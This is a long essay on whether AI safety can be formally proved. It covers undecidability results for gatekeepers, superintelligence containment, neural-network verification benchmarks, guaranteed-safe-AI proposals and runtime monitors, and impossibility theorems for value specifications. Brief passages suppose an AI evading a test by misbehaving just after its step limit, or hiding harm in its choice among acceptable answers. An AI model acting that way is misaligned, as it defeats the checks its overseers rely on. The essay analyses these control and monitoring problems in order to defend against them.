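The proof is correct, but it defines safety as never making a false claim, which is far from the ordinary meaning. Such an AI could still give someone accurate instructions for building a weapon, while one that was wrong about a contrived program might hurt nobody. The human's advantage also exists only because the program consults the AI. If it consulted the human instead, the AI could solve the problem and the human could not. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that real deployments may rely on other, more practical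 meanings of safety and trust.

### Time limits

Gatekeepers can avoid undecidability by limiting how long programs run. A gatekeeper can always decide whether a program performs the forbidden action within T steps by running it in isolation for T steps and watching. One might hope to get the answer faster by reading the code.

Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct checker can be fast for every program. For any checker that is supposed to be always right, one can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code with limit T. If the verdict is "permitted", the program performs the forbidden action, and otherwise it does nothing. Any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act on it is therefore wrong. So on an ordinary computer, an always-correct checker needs at least about T/c steps for this program, where c is a constant that depends on the checker. The program's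 length grows only with the logarithm of T.

Pérez-Acle also tested this on eight gatekeepers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that simulated the program for the whole limit was right every time. At every limit, the other seven, including one that simulated the program for half the limit, were wrong about the program written against them.

Real computers have finite memory, so every question about their behaviour is decidable in principle, but checking can take far too many steps to be practical. A machine with only 300 bits of memory, enough to store about 37 characters of text, has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and in the worst case a checker needs a number of steps on that scale.

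The worst case, however, is a program written to defeat the checker. Other programs can be easier to check. A program that adds up a trillion numbers runs for at least a trillion steps, but a proof that it never deletes a file can be very short. A checker can be fast and never wrong if it sometimes returns no verdict.

### How common are the hard cases?

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions to see how often a short test misses unsafe programs that nobody designed to defeat it. About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9%, and a 32-step test 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

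Longer tests did not help in the same way with the rule about secrets. Among the longest programs, the test wrongly rejected about 0.37% of those that complied, however long it ran. A 4,096-step test wrongly rejected 5,434 programs in all. Each published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one copy of the program was always ahead when the test stopped, and the test found a difference.

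These numbers suggest that undecidability rarely matters for random code, but they probably understate the problem a little because Pérez-Acle excluded programs whose true status the analysis could not settle, and short tests may do worse on those. More importantly, random programs are not designed to evade tests. A person or AI system that knows a test lasts 128 steps can write a program that misbehaves at step 129.

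### Admitting enough safe programs

A gatekeeper usually doesn't have to admit every safe program. Let P be the set of all safe programs and O the set of programs that the gatekeeper must admit because somebody needs them. The gatekeeper succeeds if the set A of programs it admits contains everything in O and nothing outside P, which in symbols is

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

Such a gatekeeper can give a verdict on every program exactly when some decidable set A contains all of O and lies within P. If the gatekeeper is allowed to never reach a verdict on some programs, A only needs to be confirmable. In a trivial example, O consists of the two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. The gatekeeper can recognise these from their text and reject everything else.

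Less trivial gatekeepers are in daily use. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the core of the operating system, but only after a verifier has proved them safe. The verifier also rejects some safe programs, which programmers can often rewrite in a form that passes. In a related scheme, proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof that it is safe, and the gatekeeper only has to check the proof.

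A crude list can exclude many safe programs, though. Pérez-Acle looked at every program in a very simple model of computation and admitted only those that did not contain the forbidden action. This list included 71.9% of the safe programs with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A better verifier would admit more. The theorem shows that no verifier can certify every safe program, but it doesn't limit how many useful ones a verifier could certify.

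### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

Alfonseca and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion in the 2021 journal version of *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They define a superintelligent machine as one that can simulate any program and takes the state of the world as its input. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm humans and allows it to act otherwise. No procedure can decide which inputs lead to harm, so they conclude that "total containment is, in principle, impossible".

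This result depends heavily on the requirement to allow every harmless action. Most people would say a strategy contained the machine if it blocked all harmful actions and a few harmless ones, but such a strategy does not meet this definition of containment. The theorem does not establish how much useful work a machine could do under such a strategy.

Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that formal verification cannot help, because it works only for restricted classes of programs and a superintelligence would have to be able to run any program. But seL4's integrity theorem holds whatever programs run on the kernel, because the kernel controls the only route to the data. Their argument assumes that the machine has access to an operation that harms humans, and a kernel like seL4 is designed to deny programs access to such operations.

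This is much harder to do for an AI that gives people advice. Nobody can list the sentences that might lead a reader to do harm, and blocking all sentences would make the AI useless. This serious problem comes from the difficulty of describing people and harm, and it would remain even if the halting problem had a solution.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes another part of the argument, in which Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem to claim that we might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. Fox argues that the theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral. Rice's theorem is about the function a program computes, but whether a machine is contained also depends on what it is connected to. This objection does not affect the direct argument from halting,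 which does not need Rice's theorem.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But a machine that can run any program can still behave predictably, as a general-purpose computer would if it ran only a clock program for years.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people use phones every day without a proof that no app will start a nuclear war. They doubt that such practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and they may well be right, but they acknowledge that computability theory cannot answer the question. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, also points out that the argument does not rule out practical work on the foundations of AI safety.

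### Building from parts that halt

If no checker works for arbitrary programs, developers can limit themselves to programs built in ways that make a proof possible. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose starting from a few operations proved to have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This produces infinitely many systems that provably have the property. They present this as support for Tegmark and Omohundro, who want developers to design AI systems to be provable from the start.

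Their main example of such a property is halting. A standard neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, so one pass through it always ends. If the input is L bits long, one could in principle run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and have a "judge" program mark each output as acceptable or not. A message of 100 characters at 8 bits each would require more than 10²⁴⁰ runs.

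Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter as a more practical option. The judge checks each output as the system runs and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. A one-line proof guarantees that the combined system satisfies the judge on every input. However, the guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

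They also note that the guarantee may no longer hold when a developer runs the model in a loop, as in an AI agent that keeps acting until it decides it has finished. Such a loop may never end, so a judge waiting for the final output may never see one. Their simplest remedy is a counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps. They suggest a limit on the order of 2⁸⁰ steps, which they call tractable, although a computer doing a billion steps per second would need about 38 million years to reach it.

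They also suggest giving the system a goal with a growing penalty for time, so that the penalty eventually outweighs the gain from continuing. I would not count this as a guarantee of halting, because it works only if the system pursues that goal, which the proof was supposed to establish.

Knowing that a program always halts is also not enough to decide whether it is safe. Suppose a program takes a number n, simulates M for n steps, and misbehaves if M has halted by then. This program always halts, but it is safe on every input exactly when M never halts. Exhaustive checking requires limits on both input size and running time, and Melo and colleagues' neural network has both.

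A more serious problem is that harmlessness is much harder to preserve than halting when operations are combined. Two operations that each halt will also halt when run one after the other. But bleach and ammonia are each fairly safe to use alone, and mixing them produces toxic gas. To prove a system harmless from its parts, designers have to prove something about how the parts interact, and knowing that the parts are additions and multiplications helps very little with that.

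Melo and colleagues show that a limit on running time makes it possible in principle to decide whether a system is aligned with its judge, but they note that the system may turn out not to be.

### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that considering only finite, halting machines does not solve the problem. He accepts that one can certify a single fixed finite system, though in the worst case this takes an enormous amount of computation. But an AGI that rewrites itself may turn into many different systems, and a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no procedure can certify every property that holds across all possible finite configurations. However, developers only need to cover the configurations their system can reach, and they can restrict those.

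Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can determine for every system whether its next modification will preserve a safety property. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe after a modification. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and therefore only for narrow AI.

The theorem does not support this conclusion, because a question can be undecidable in general and easy in a particular case. Take a system whose first version answers every question with 1, whose second version answers with 2, and so on. Its behaviour changes with every modification. Yet it is easy to prove that every version will answer every question, which is a property Gumbau Mezquita uses as an example. (The modification rule can still break other systems, as his theorem requires.)

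A more useful system could require every modification to come with a proof that the new version is safe and will apply the same test to its successors. If the first version is safe, then by induction every later one is too, as long as the proof system is sound and its assumptions about the world continue to hold. Gumbau Mezquita discusses similar restrictions but treats them as a sacrifice of generality.

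He also argues that supervision by other AI systems cannot help, because any supervisor able to audit an AGI would itself be an AGI that needed certifying. This is a reasonable worry about a supervisor that has to work out for itself what the other system will do. Checking a proof is much easier, and the checker does not have to be as intelligent as the system that wrote the proof.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that no general theorem can show whether a particular deployed system will become unsafe. If proofs were required, the system would in practice have to reject every harmless modification that nobody could prove safe. For a large neural network, that might be nearly all harmless modifications, because a proof about even one fixed version can take enormous resources.

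## Can a neural network and the world it acts in be modelled well enough for a proof?

How hard it is to prove something about a fixed network depends on the network's size and the property being proved. Current tools can prove some properties of the outputs of networks with millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. But a proof that those outputs do no harm also needs a model of the world, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can build a good enough one.

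### Bounding a network's outputs

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

Take a tiny network that measures how far apart two sensor readings x and y are. It has two neurons,

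a = ReLU(x − y) and b = ReLU(y − x),

and its output is a + b. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.3 when both readings are between 0.4 and 0.6.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the smallest and largest value each quantity could have. Here x − y is between −0.2 and 0.2, so a is between 0 and 0.2. The same is true of b, so the output is between 0 and 0.4. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove the property, because 0.4 is more than 0.3. The bound is too loose because interval arithmetic ignores that a and b can't both be positive.

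A verifier can fix this by splitting the problem into cases. If x ≥ y, then b is 0 and the output is at most 0.2. If x < y, then a is 0 and the output is again at most 0.2. The property therefore holds for every pair of readings in the range.

Bounding each neuron with a straight line instead of a fixed number is often faster. For any total s between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(s) is at most s/2 + 0.1. So a is at most (x − y)/2 + 0.1, and b is at most (y − x)/2 + 0.1. When we add these bounds, x and y cancel, so a + b is at most 0.2, and we don't need to split into cases. The best current tools calculate such lines on graphics chips and split only when the lines are too loose.

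### Why some networks are hard to verify

Each neuron in a ReLU network can be on or off, so a proof about a network with 300 neurons could require checking 2³⁰⁰ cases. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether any input in a region violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids this kind of explosion for every network. Proposed solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds a solution quickly, and a fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them.

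The proof encodes logic puzzles as networks. Each input is 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition that at least one of p, q and r is true becomes the term ReLU(1 − p − q − r), which is 0 exactly when the condition holds. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network also adds ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, a term that is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The sum of all these terms can reach 0 only if some assignment satisfies every condition, so a fast verifier could also solve the puzzles quickly.

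Like the halting problem result, this one is about the worst case. Katz and colleagues also verified networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid other aircraft. Each of its 45 networks has 300 neurons, takes five inputs describing the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions. They checked, for example, that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some of the original checks took days, and others never finished.

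### What the strongest verifiers can prove

Developers of these tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track. It proved 1,493 properties, found counterexamples to the other 1,082, and gave no wrong answers. The tools now had only 116 seconds for each of the 186 aircraft checks.

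Some of the problems in the competition were:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers for nine simulated tasks | 1,000–4,000 | The system stays safe from every state that a certificate labels safe |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases gets the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is sensible over a range of positions and speeds |
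| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The label stays the same under small changes to the image |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when some or all of the pixels change slightly |

The transformers and the VGG16 network were in a separate track, so the winner's totals don't include them. Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty. For example, the main track included an image generator with up to 68 million parameters, but it had only five inputs, so the verifier had a much smaller space to search.

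The transformers are the most relevant to current AI because language models are also transformers. The team that proposed them made them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component because full-sized transformers are hard to verify. A language model with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is about 40,000 times their size. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle.

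He also warns that a proof is irrelevant if it treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers. A version of this problem arose in the competition, where some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. When the organisers also accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by up to a millionth, the number of tools with at least one faulty result rose from three to five. "Irrelevant" still seems too strong, since a verifier can include rounding error in its bounds, and at least one of the tools does.

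Most of these verifiers are large programs that people have to trust, unlike the small proof checkers that mathematicians use. Kaulen and colleagues hope to eventually require each tool to produce a proof that another program can check. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced another round for July 2026, so the 2025 results may already understate what the tools can do.

### Robust and harmful

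Most of the image properties in the table are forms of local robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. The transformers take images with 3,072 colour values. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, a single proof covers up to 3³⁰⁷² images. Nobody could test that many, but they would all look the same to a person. Another benchmark covers camera movements, but only of around a hundredth of a millimetre.

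A robust classifier can also be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust. The transformers classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and a robustness proof for a misclassified image would guarantee that slightly altered versions of it get the same wrong label.

Sometimes a small change to the input should change the answer. "Take 10 mg" and "take 100 mg" differ by one character. A filter for dangerous medical advice that gave both the same label would be robust to that change, but it could let through a fatal overdose.

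The sentence classifiers in the competition show how far this is from proving a chatbot harmless. One of them detects whether a user is asking if the chatbot is a robot. A separate language model turns each question and its paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier then draws a box around these lists and tries to prove that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. Even a successful proof doesn't cover the model that produced the numbers, a new paraphrase that falls outside the box, or what the chatbot says after the classifier recognises the question.

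### Proofs about a modelled world

Each of the nine control tasks in the table combines a network, the controller, with a model of the system it controls. A second network, the certificate, labels some of the system's states as safe. The verifier has to prove that every labelled state satisfies the safety requirement, and that the controller's next action from any labelled state leads to another labelled state. If both are true, the modelled system stays safe forever when it starts in a labelled state. But these systems are small, and the full state of each one consists of two to six numbers.

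Similar certificates can bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state when the system has random disturbances. Suppose a function V gives every state a score of zero or more, with at most 1 wherever the system can start and at least 100 in every unsafe state. If the score never rises on average from one step to the next, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. For the same reason, someone who starts a fair game with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever having £100.

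Đorđe Žikelić and colleagues used certificates of this type in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) to prove bounds on the probability that neural controllers would guide a simulated agent safely through a nine-room environment. So quantitative guarantees for neural networks exist, at least for small simulated systems.

A guarantee for a physical system also needs a bound on the difference between the model and reality. In one competition problem about a small four-rotor aircraft, the designers replaced the equations of motion with a ReLU neural network trained to approximate them, because ReLU is easier for verifiers to handle. A proof about this model doesn't guarantee how a real aircraft will behave until someone bounds both the approximation error and effects like wind that the original equations may leave out.

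### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that nobody will in the near term find strong guarantees of this kind for the most serious AI threats. He says biology has nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and human society would be even harder to model. For example, a chatbot's developer can't know whether a user will post its answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger.

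Dickson's main example is the suggestion by Tegmark and Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines could come with proofs of safety. He argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus would do to someone is to simulate the virus and the person's body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

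A simulation also needs accurate data about the starting state of whatever it simulates. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping may have advanced since then, but researchers would need to map many orders of magnitude more.

Dickson expects any guarantees to cover only rough approximations of the world, and only for short periods. The approximations become less accurate as the world changes, for example as human drivers get used to autonomous cars.

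Dickson points out that even very successful verification has had a narrower scope. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof covered bugs in the software, not whether the lander would reach the ground safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those numbers, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

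Hatfield-Dodds's more basic objection to guaranteed safe AI is that it moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather list specific threats and ask whether each one could happen. He thinks proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

### Models that are vague but true

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that a safety proof doesn't need a precise prediction. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The model can't predict the actual temperature, but engineers can use the limit in a proof if it is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such conservative models, which allow too many possibilities rather than too few.

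A conservative model is a good answer to the objection about data because it can start from a whole range of states, whereas a precise simulation has to start from one exact state. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024) aimed for a limit on the probability of harm that holds for every starting condition in an infinite family. People would still have to show that the real starting conditions belong to the family, but that usually takes much less data than measuring them exactly.

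Dickson also complains that advocates promise a failure rate of zero, but many of the proposals require only a proven limit on the probability of failure.

Defenders apply the same idea to viruses. One could model how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, instead of simulating a whole body. If no combination lets the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a conservative test.

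But the model would have to be right about every one of those interactions, and infection is only one kind of harm. A DNA sequence might code for a toxin, or someone might insert it directly into human cells with gene editing, as Dickson points out. A simpler option is a machine that makes only sequences on a biosafety board's approved list. A proof about that machine needs no biology, because the board decides which sequences are safe.

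A model can also be good enough for its purpose without being provably conservative. To train a table-tennis robot in simulation, Google DeepMind modelled the soft rubber of the bat as three imaginary springs, which worked well enough. But nobody had proved a limit on the resulting error. A safety proof would need such a limit, and finding one may be much harder than building a robot that plays well.

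Defenders add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit, as with the valve. Hatfield-Dodds's alternative also relies on such assumptions, since anyone who asks whether a threat could happen is using some informal model of the world. His objection still applies when the formal model is too large for anyone to realistically check its assumptions.

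### Checking during use

A guarantee that holds for only a few seconds can be enough if there is always a safe way to stop. Suppose an AI flies a drone at up to 10 metres per second and must never cross a fence. A simple backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so the drone needs at most 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If the AI makes a decision every tenth of a second, the drone moves at most one metre between decisions. A checker therefore lets the AI keep flying while the drone is at least 11 metres from the fence, and otherwise has the backup controller brake.

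*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a general design of this kind, in which the verifier only has to show that the backup controller could still recover after the next couple of steps. This avoids Hatfield-Dodds's objection about the size of AI models, because nobody has to verify the AI itself.

The proof still depends on the drone braking as well as the model assumes. If a strong wind halved its braking power, the drone would need 20 metres to stop, and it might already be too close to stop in time when the checker reacted. A monitor that compares the drone's actual movements with the model could detect the wind's effect earlier and increase the margin. This helps with gradual changes, but much less when the first sign of an error in the model is an accident. Some harmful actions, such as publishing bad medical advice or releasing a virus, also have no equivalent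 of braking.

The same reply accepts that the approach is poorly suited to chatbots, because language is too open-ended, and to problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It proposes narrower uses such as electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is better understood, and argues that many separate narrow systems could together do a large share of the useful work. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that specialised, verified software can compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best, so there may be strong commercial pressure to use the general system anyway.

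A capable AI might also hide something harmful in its choice among several acceptable answers. Defenders suggest requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline to answer, which would leave it very little influence. But few engineering problems have a single correct solution, so people would have to add requirements until only one was left.

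Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a machine matches the one in the proof without inspecting every chip for defects and hidden changes. Defenders suggest cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. These could work for software running on trusted chips, but Ammann still lists the problem as open in 2026.

### A bound on harm without knowing the true model

If nobody knows which world model is right, a safety check can use many of them. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a system that assigns a probability to each of many theories of the world and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Before an agent acts, the system searches for a still-plausible theory that predicts harm, and it blocks the action if the predicted risk is too high.

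A simplified version of their argument uses the same mathematics as the £1 game. Let p be the probability that the system initially gives the true theory. If the data come from the true theory, then 1 divided by the theory's current probability never rises on average. This value starts at 1/p, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/(δp) is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability of the true theory always stays above δp.

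The system can therefore keep every theory whose current probability is at least δp, and take the most pessimistic one:

*With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of an action is never more than the highest risk given by any theory with probability at least δp.*

For example, if p is 1/100 and δ is 1/20, the system keeps every theory whose probability is at least 1/2,000. If the most pessimistic of these gives an action a 0.5% chance of causing harm, then the true chance is at most 0.5% in 95% of cases.

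This result holds even if the world changes, as long as the true theory describes how it changes. But the true theory has to be on the list from the start, and someone has to know a lower limit for p. The system also has to calculate all the probabilities correctly, which is intractable for a rich set of theories, and each theory has to define harm in a way that people accept.

A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but usually makes p smaller. If a theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, a standard way of assigning probabilities gives it about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The system would then have to keep extremely implausible theories. Some of these will predict disaster from almost any action, so the system might never let the agent do anything.

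Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to build "Scientist AI", a system for monitoring and restraining AI agents. LawZero has received 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Such a system could be useful even if its probabilities were approximate, but the theorem wouldn't then guarantee that its risk estimates were high enough.

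### What ARIA has built so far

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the largest test of these ideas described here. It runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. Its original plan was to use advanced AI in safety-critical industries, with a mathematical limit on the probability of harm.

The programme has since moved away from this plan. When it gave up on specialised AI, it moved the £18 million for that work to general tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It also dropped a planned funding round for applications in the physical world and made cybersecurity the priority. Ammann has kept that focus since replacing Dalrymple as director. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the cybersecurity funding as still open.

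Some of the earlier projects continue. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now working with companies on possible uses. But the programme has not yet reported a quantitative guarantee for an AI system in real use. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann describes systems with such guarantees as something the programme hopes to produce.

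ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, but the change also avoids much of the difficulty that Dickson describes. In November 2025 Dalrymple told ARIA that his leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between critical systems such as power grids. A firewall handles messages in exactly defined formats, so its world model can be far simpler than a model of a human body. Attackers have already failed to break verified software, including seL4, in an American programme that tested it on a helicopter.

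Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help much more with proofs than with models, and that it wouldn't help enough with models until superintelligence arrived, which would be too late. AI has since become very good at proofs. Ammann is betting that it can also help people write models, for example by finding cases that a draft has missed. This seems likely to work well for software and electronics, where engineers can check a model against a design. For climate, epidemics and the economy, where the causes are uncertain, she suggests that verifiers may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness.

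## Why can a specification of values not be proved right in the way a program can?

Engineers who doubt a model of a power grid can compare it with the real grid, but nobody has anything similar to compare a value specification with. Proving that a specification V is right requires a precise definition of "right", which means writing a second formal standard, R, and proving that V agrees with it. If R is mistaken, though, V may be mistaken in the same way. Ruling this out requires proving R right, which takes a third standard, and so on forever.

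The same regress exists for ordinary programs, but it usually ends after one step, because the user can settle what "remove duplicates" meant. People disagree about who has the authority to settle moral questions, and anyone they choose could be wrong.

There are three ways to stop the regress:

- *Stipulate axioms.* Accept some moral principles without proof, and prove the rest from them.
- *Defer to a procedure.* Define the right answer as whatever some process would produce, such as long reflection by many people, and prove that the system follows the process.
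- *Accept support short of proof.* Check, for example, whether the specification agrees with moral verdicts that people are already sure of.

Axioms work very well in arithmetic because almost everyone accepts them and nobody has found a contradiction in them. In ethics, however, philosophers have found contradictions between principles that seem about equally obvious.

### Obvious principles that conflict

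The clearest examples come from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of impossibility theorems in this field. Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), presents the simplest of them. To illustrate it with numbers, start with 1,000 people who have excellent lives, each with a welfare of 100, and make three changes:

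1. Raise these people to 101, and add a million people with lives barely worth living, at 1. This should not make things worse, since the original people gain and the new ones have lives worth living.
2. Bring all 1,001,000 people to 2. This should be at least as good, because a thousand people lose but a million worse-off people gain. (Anyone who thinks a million is too few can add more people in step 1.)
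3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3, which is clearly better.

So 1,001,000 people at 3 are better than 1,000 people at 100. But many people also believe that some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. If the original 1,000 people are such a population, we have a contradiction. If they aren't, we can start with a population that is.

Anyone who wants consistent axioms has to give up one of these principles. People who judge populations by total welfare give up the last one, because the total is about 3 million for the larger population and 100,000 for the smaller. They accept what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living. This is a respectable position. In a 2021 forum discussion of *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population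 Prospect Axiology*, the economist Dean Spears replied that a satisfactory population ethics is possible once philosophers stop insisting that it avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, makes that reply more costly. Adding up welfare also leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of excellent lives, and any number of lives full of suffering, there is a better population made up of the suffering lives and many lives barely worth living. Someone could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this one, for example by giving more weight to suffering. Arrhenius therefore uses a condition only slightly stronger than rejecting the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and proves that no ranking of populations meets all five of these:

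| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian dominance | If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than everyone in the other, it is the better one |
| General non-extreme priority | Giving enough people excellent lives, instead of lives barely worth living, is at least as good as a slight gain for one person |
| Non-elitism | A slight loss for one well-off person is acceptable if enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level |
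| Weak non-sadism | For some number of lives with negative welfare, adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding them |
| Weak quality addition | Adding some group of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some group of terrible lives plus any number of lives barely worth living |

The ranking has to be transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), but it may leave some populations unranked. Arrhenius also assumes that only finitely many levels of welfare lie between any two lives. Some philosophers avoid the theorem's conclusion by denying that a finite number of slight losses can turn an excellent life into a terrible one. Simon Knutsson objects to conditions that let good lives for some people make up for the suffering of others. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas gives much shorter proofs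 and corrects an apparent problem with the theorem that Arrhenius favours.

The theorems show that nobody can prove a value specification right by deriving it from all of these principles, because the principles contradict each other. They don't show that every specification is wrong, but someone has to choose which principles to give up, and people who have studied the question for decades choose differently.

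Eckersley argues that the problem also affects current decisions. Britain's National Health Service, for example, compares treatments by the years of life they add, weighted by quality, and an AI system that used this measure to allocate doctors' time would have the same conflicts. Training a system on human feedback doesn't remove these conflicts, because if the system ends up with a single complete ranking of outcomes, that ranking must violate at least one of the principles.

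### Making the objective uncertain

Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build one contested choice into a powerful system, and proposes making the system's objective uncertain instead. In the example above, the three steps and the claim that the original population is at least as good as the final one can't all be right. Suppose a system gives each of these four comparisons some probability of being wrong. At least one of them must be wrong, so the four probabilities add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 1/4 or more. In general, if the contradiction involves n + 1 comparisons, the system can't get every probability of error below 1/(n + 1).

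Alternatively, the system could leave at least two of the four pairs of outcomes unranked. Leaving only the pair of the final and original populations unranked is not enough, because the system's ranking is transitive, so accepting the three steps already ranks the final population above the original one.

This doesn't refute Arrhenius, whose theorem already allows unranked populations. A system that leaves two populations unranked still violates the condition that requires a particular ranking, but at least it doesn't act on the opposite ranking. The system also has to decide what to do when it can't rank its options. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, treating the options as equal, and looking for a better option, but admits that none is ideal.

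A developer could still prove something useful about such a system, for example that it asks a person whenever its best option is less than 90% likely to be right. But the developer would have to get those probabilities from somewhere, and nobody can check moral probabilities the way a weather forecaster can check whether it rains on 90% of the days given a 90% chance. Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful systems with uncertain objectives would be less inclined to disempower people.

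### What behaviour reveals about values

Instead of choosing axioms, developers could try to infer people's values from what they do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and works out a reward function, which scores how much the person wants each outcome. The difficulty is that people often fail to do what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore split behaviour into two parts. A reward function R describes what the person wants, and a planner p describes how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and weakness. Together they produce the person's policy π, the full list of what they do in each situation:

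p(R) = π.

Take a man called Sam, who smokes when he is alone and never near his children. Here are four explanations:

| What Sam wants (R) | How Sam chooses (p) | What a helpful AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| To smoke when alone, and not near the children | He does what he wants most | Buy him cigarettes |
| Never to smoke | He gives in to cravings when alone | Hide his cigarettes |
| To smoke near the children, and not when alone | He does what he wants least | Offer him a cigarette when the children come in |
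| Nothing in particular | He does the same things whatever he wants | Anything |

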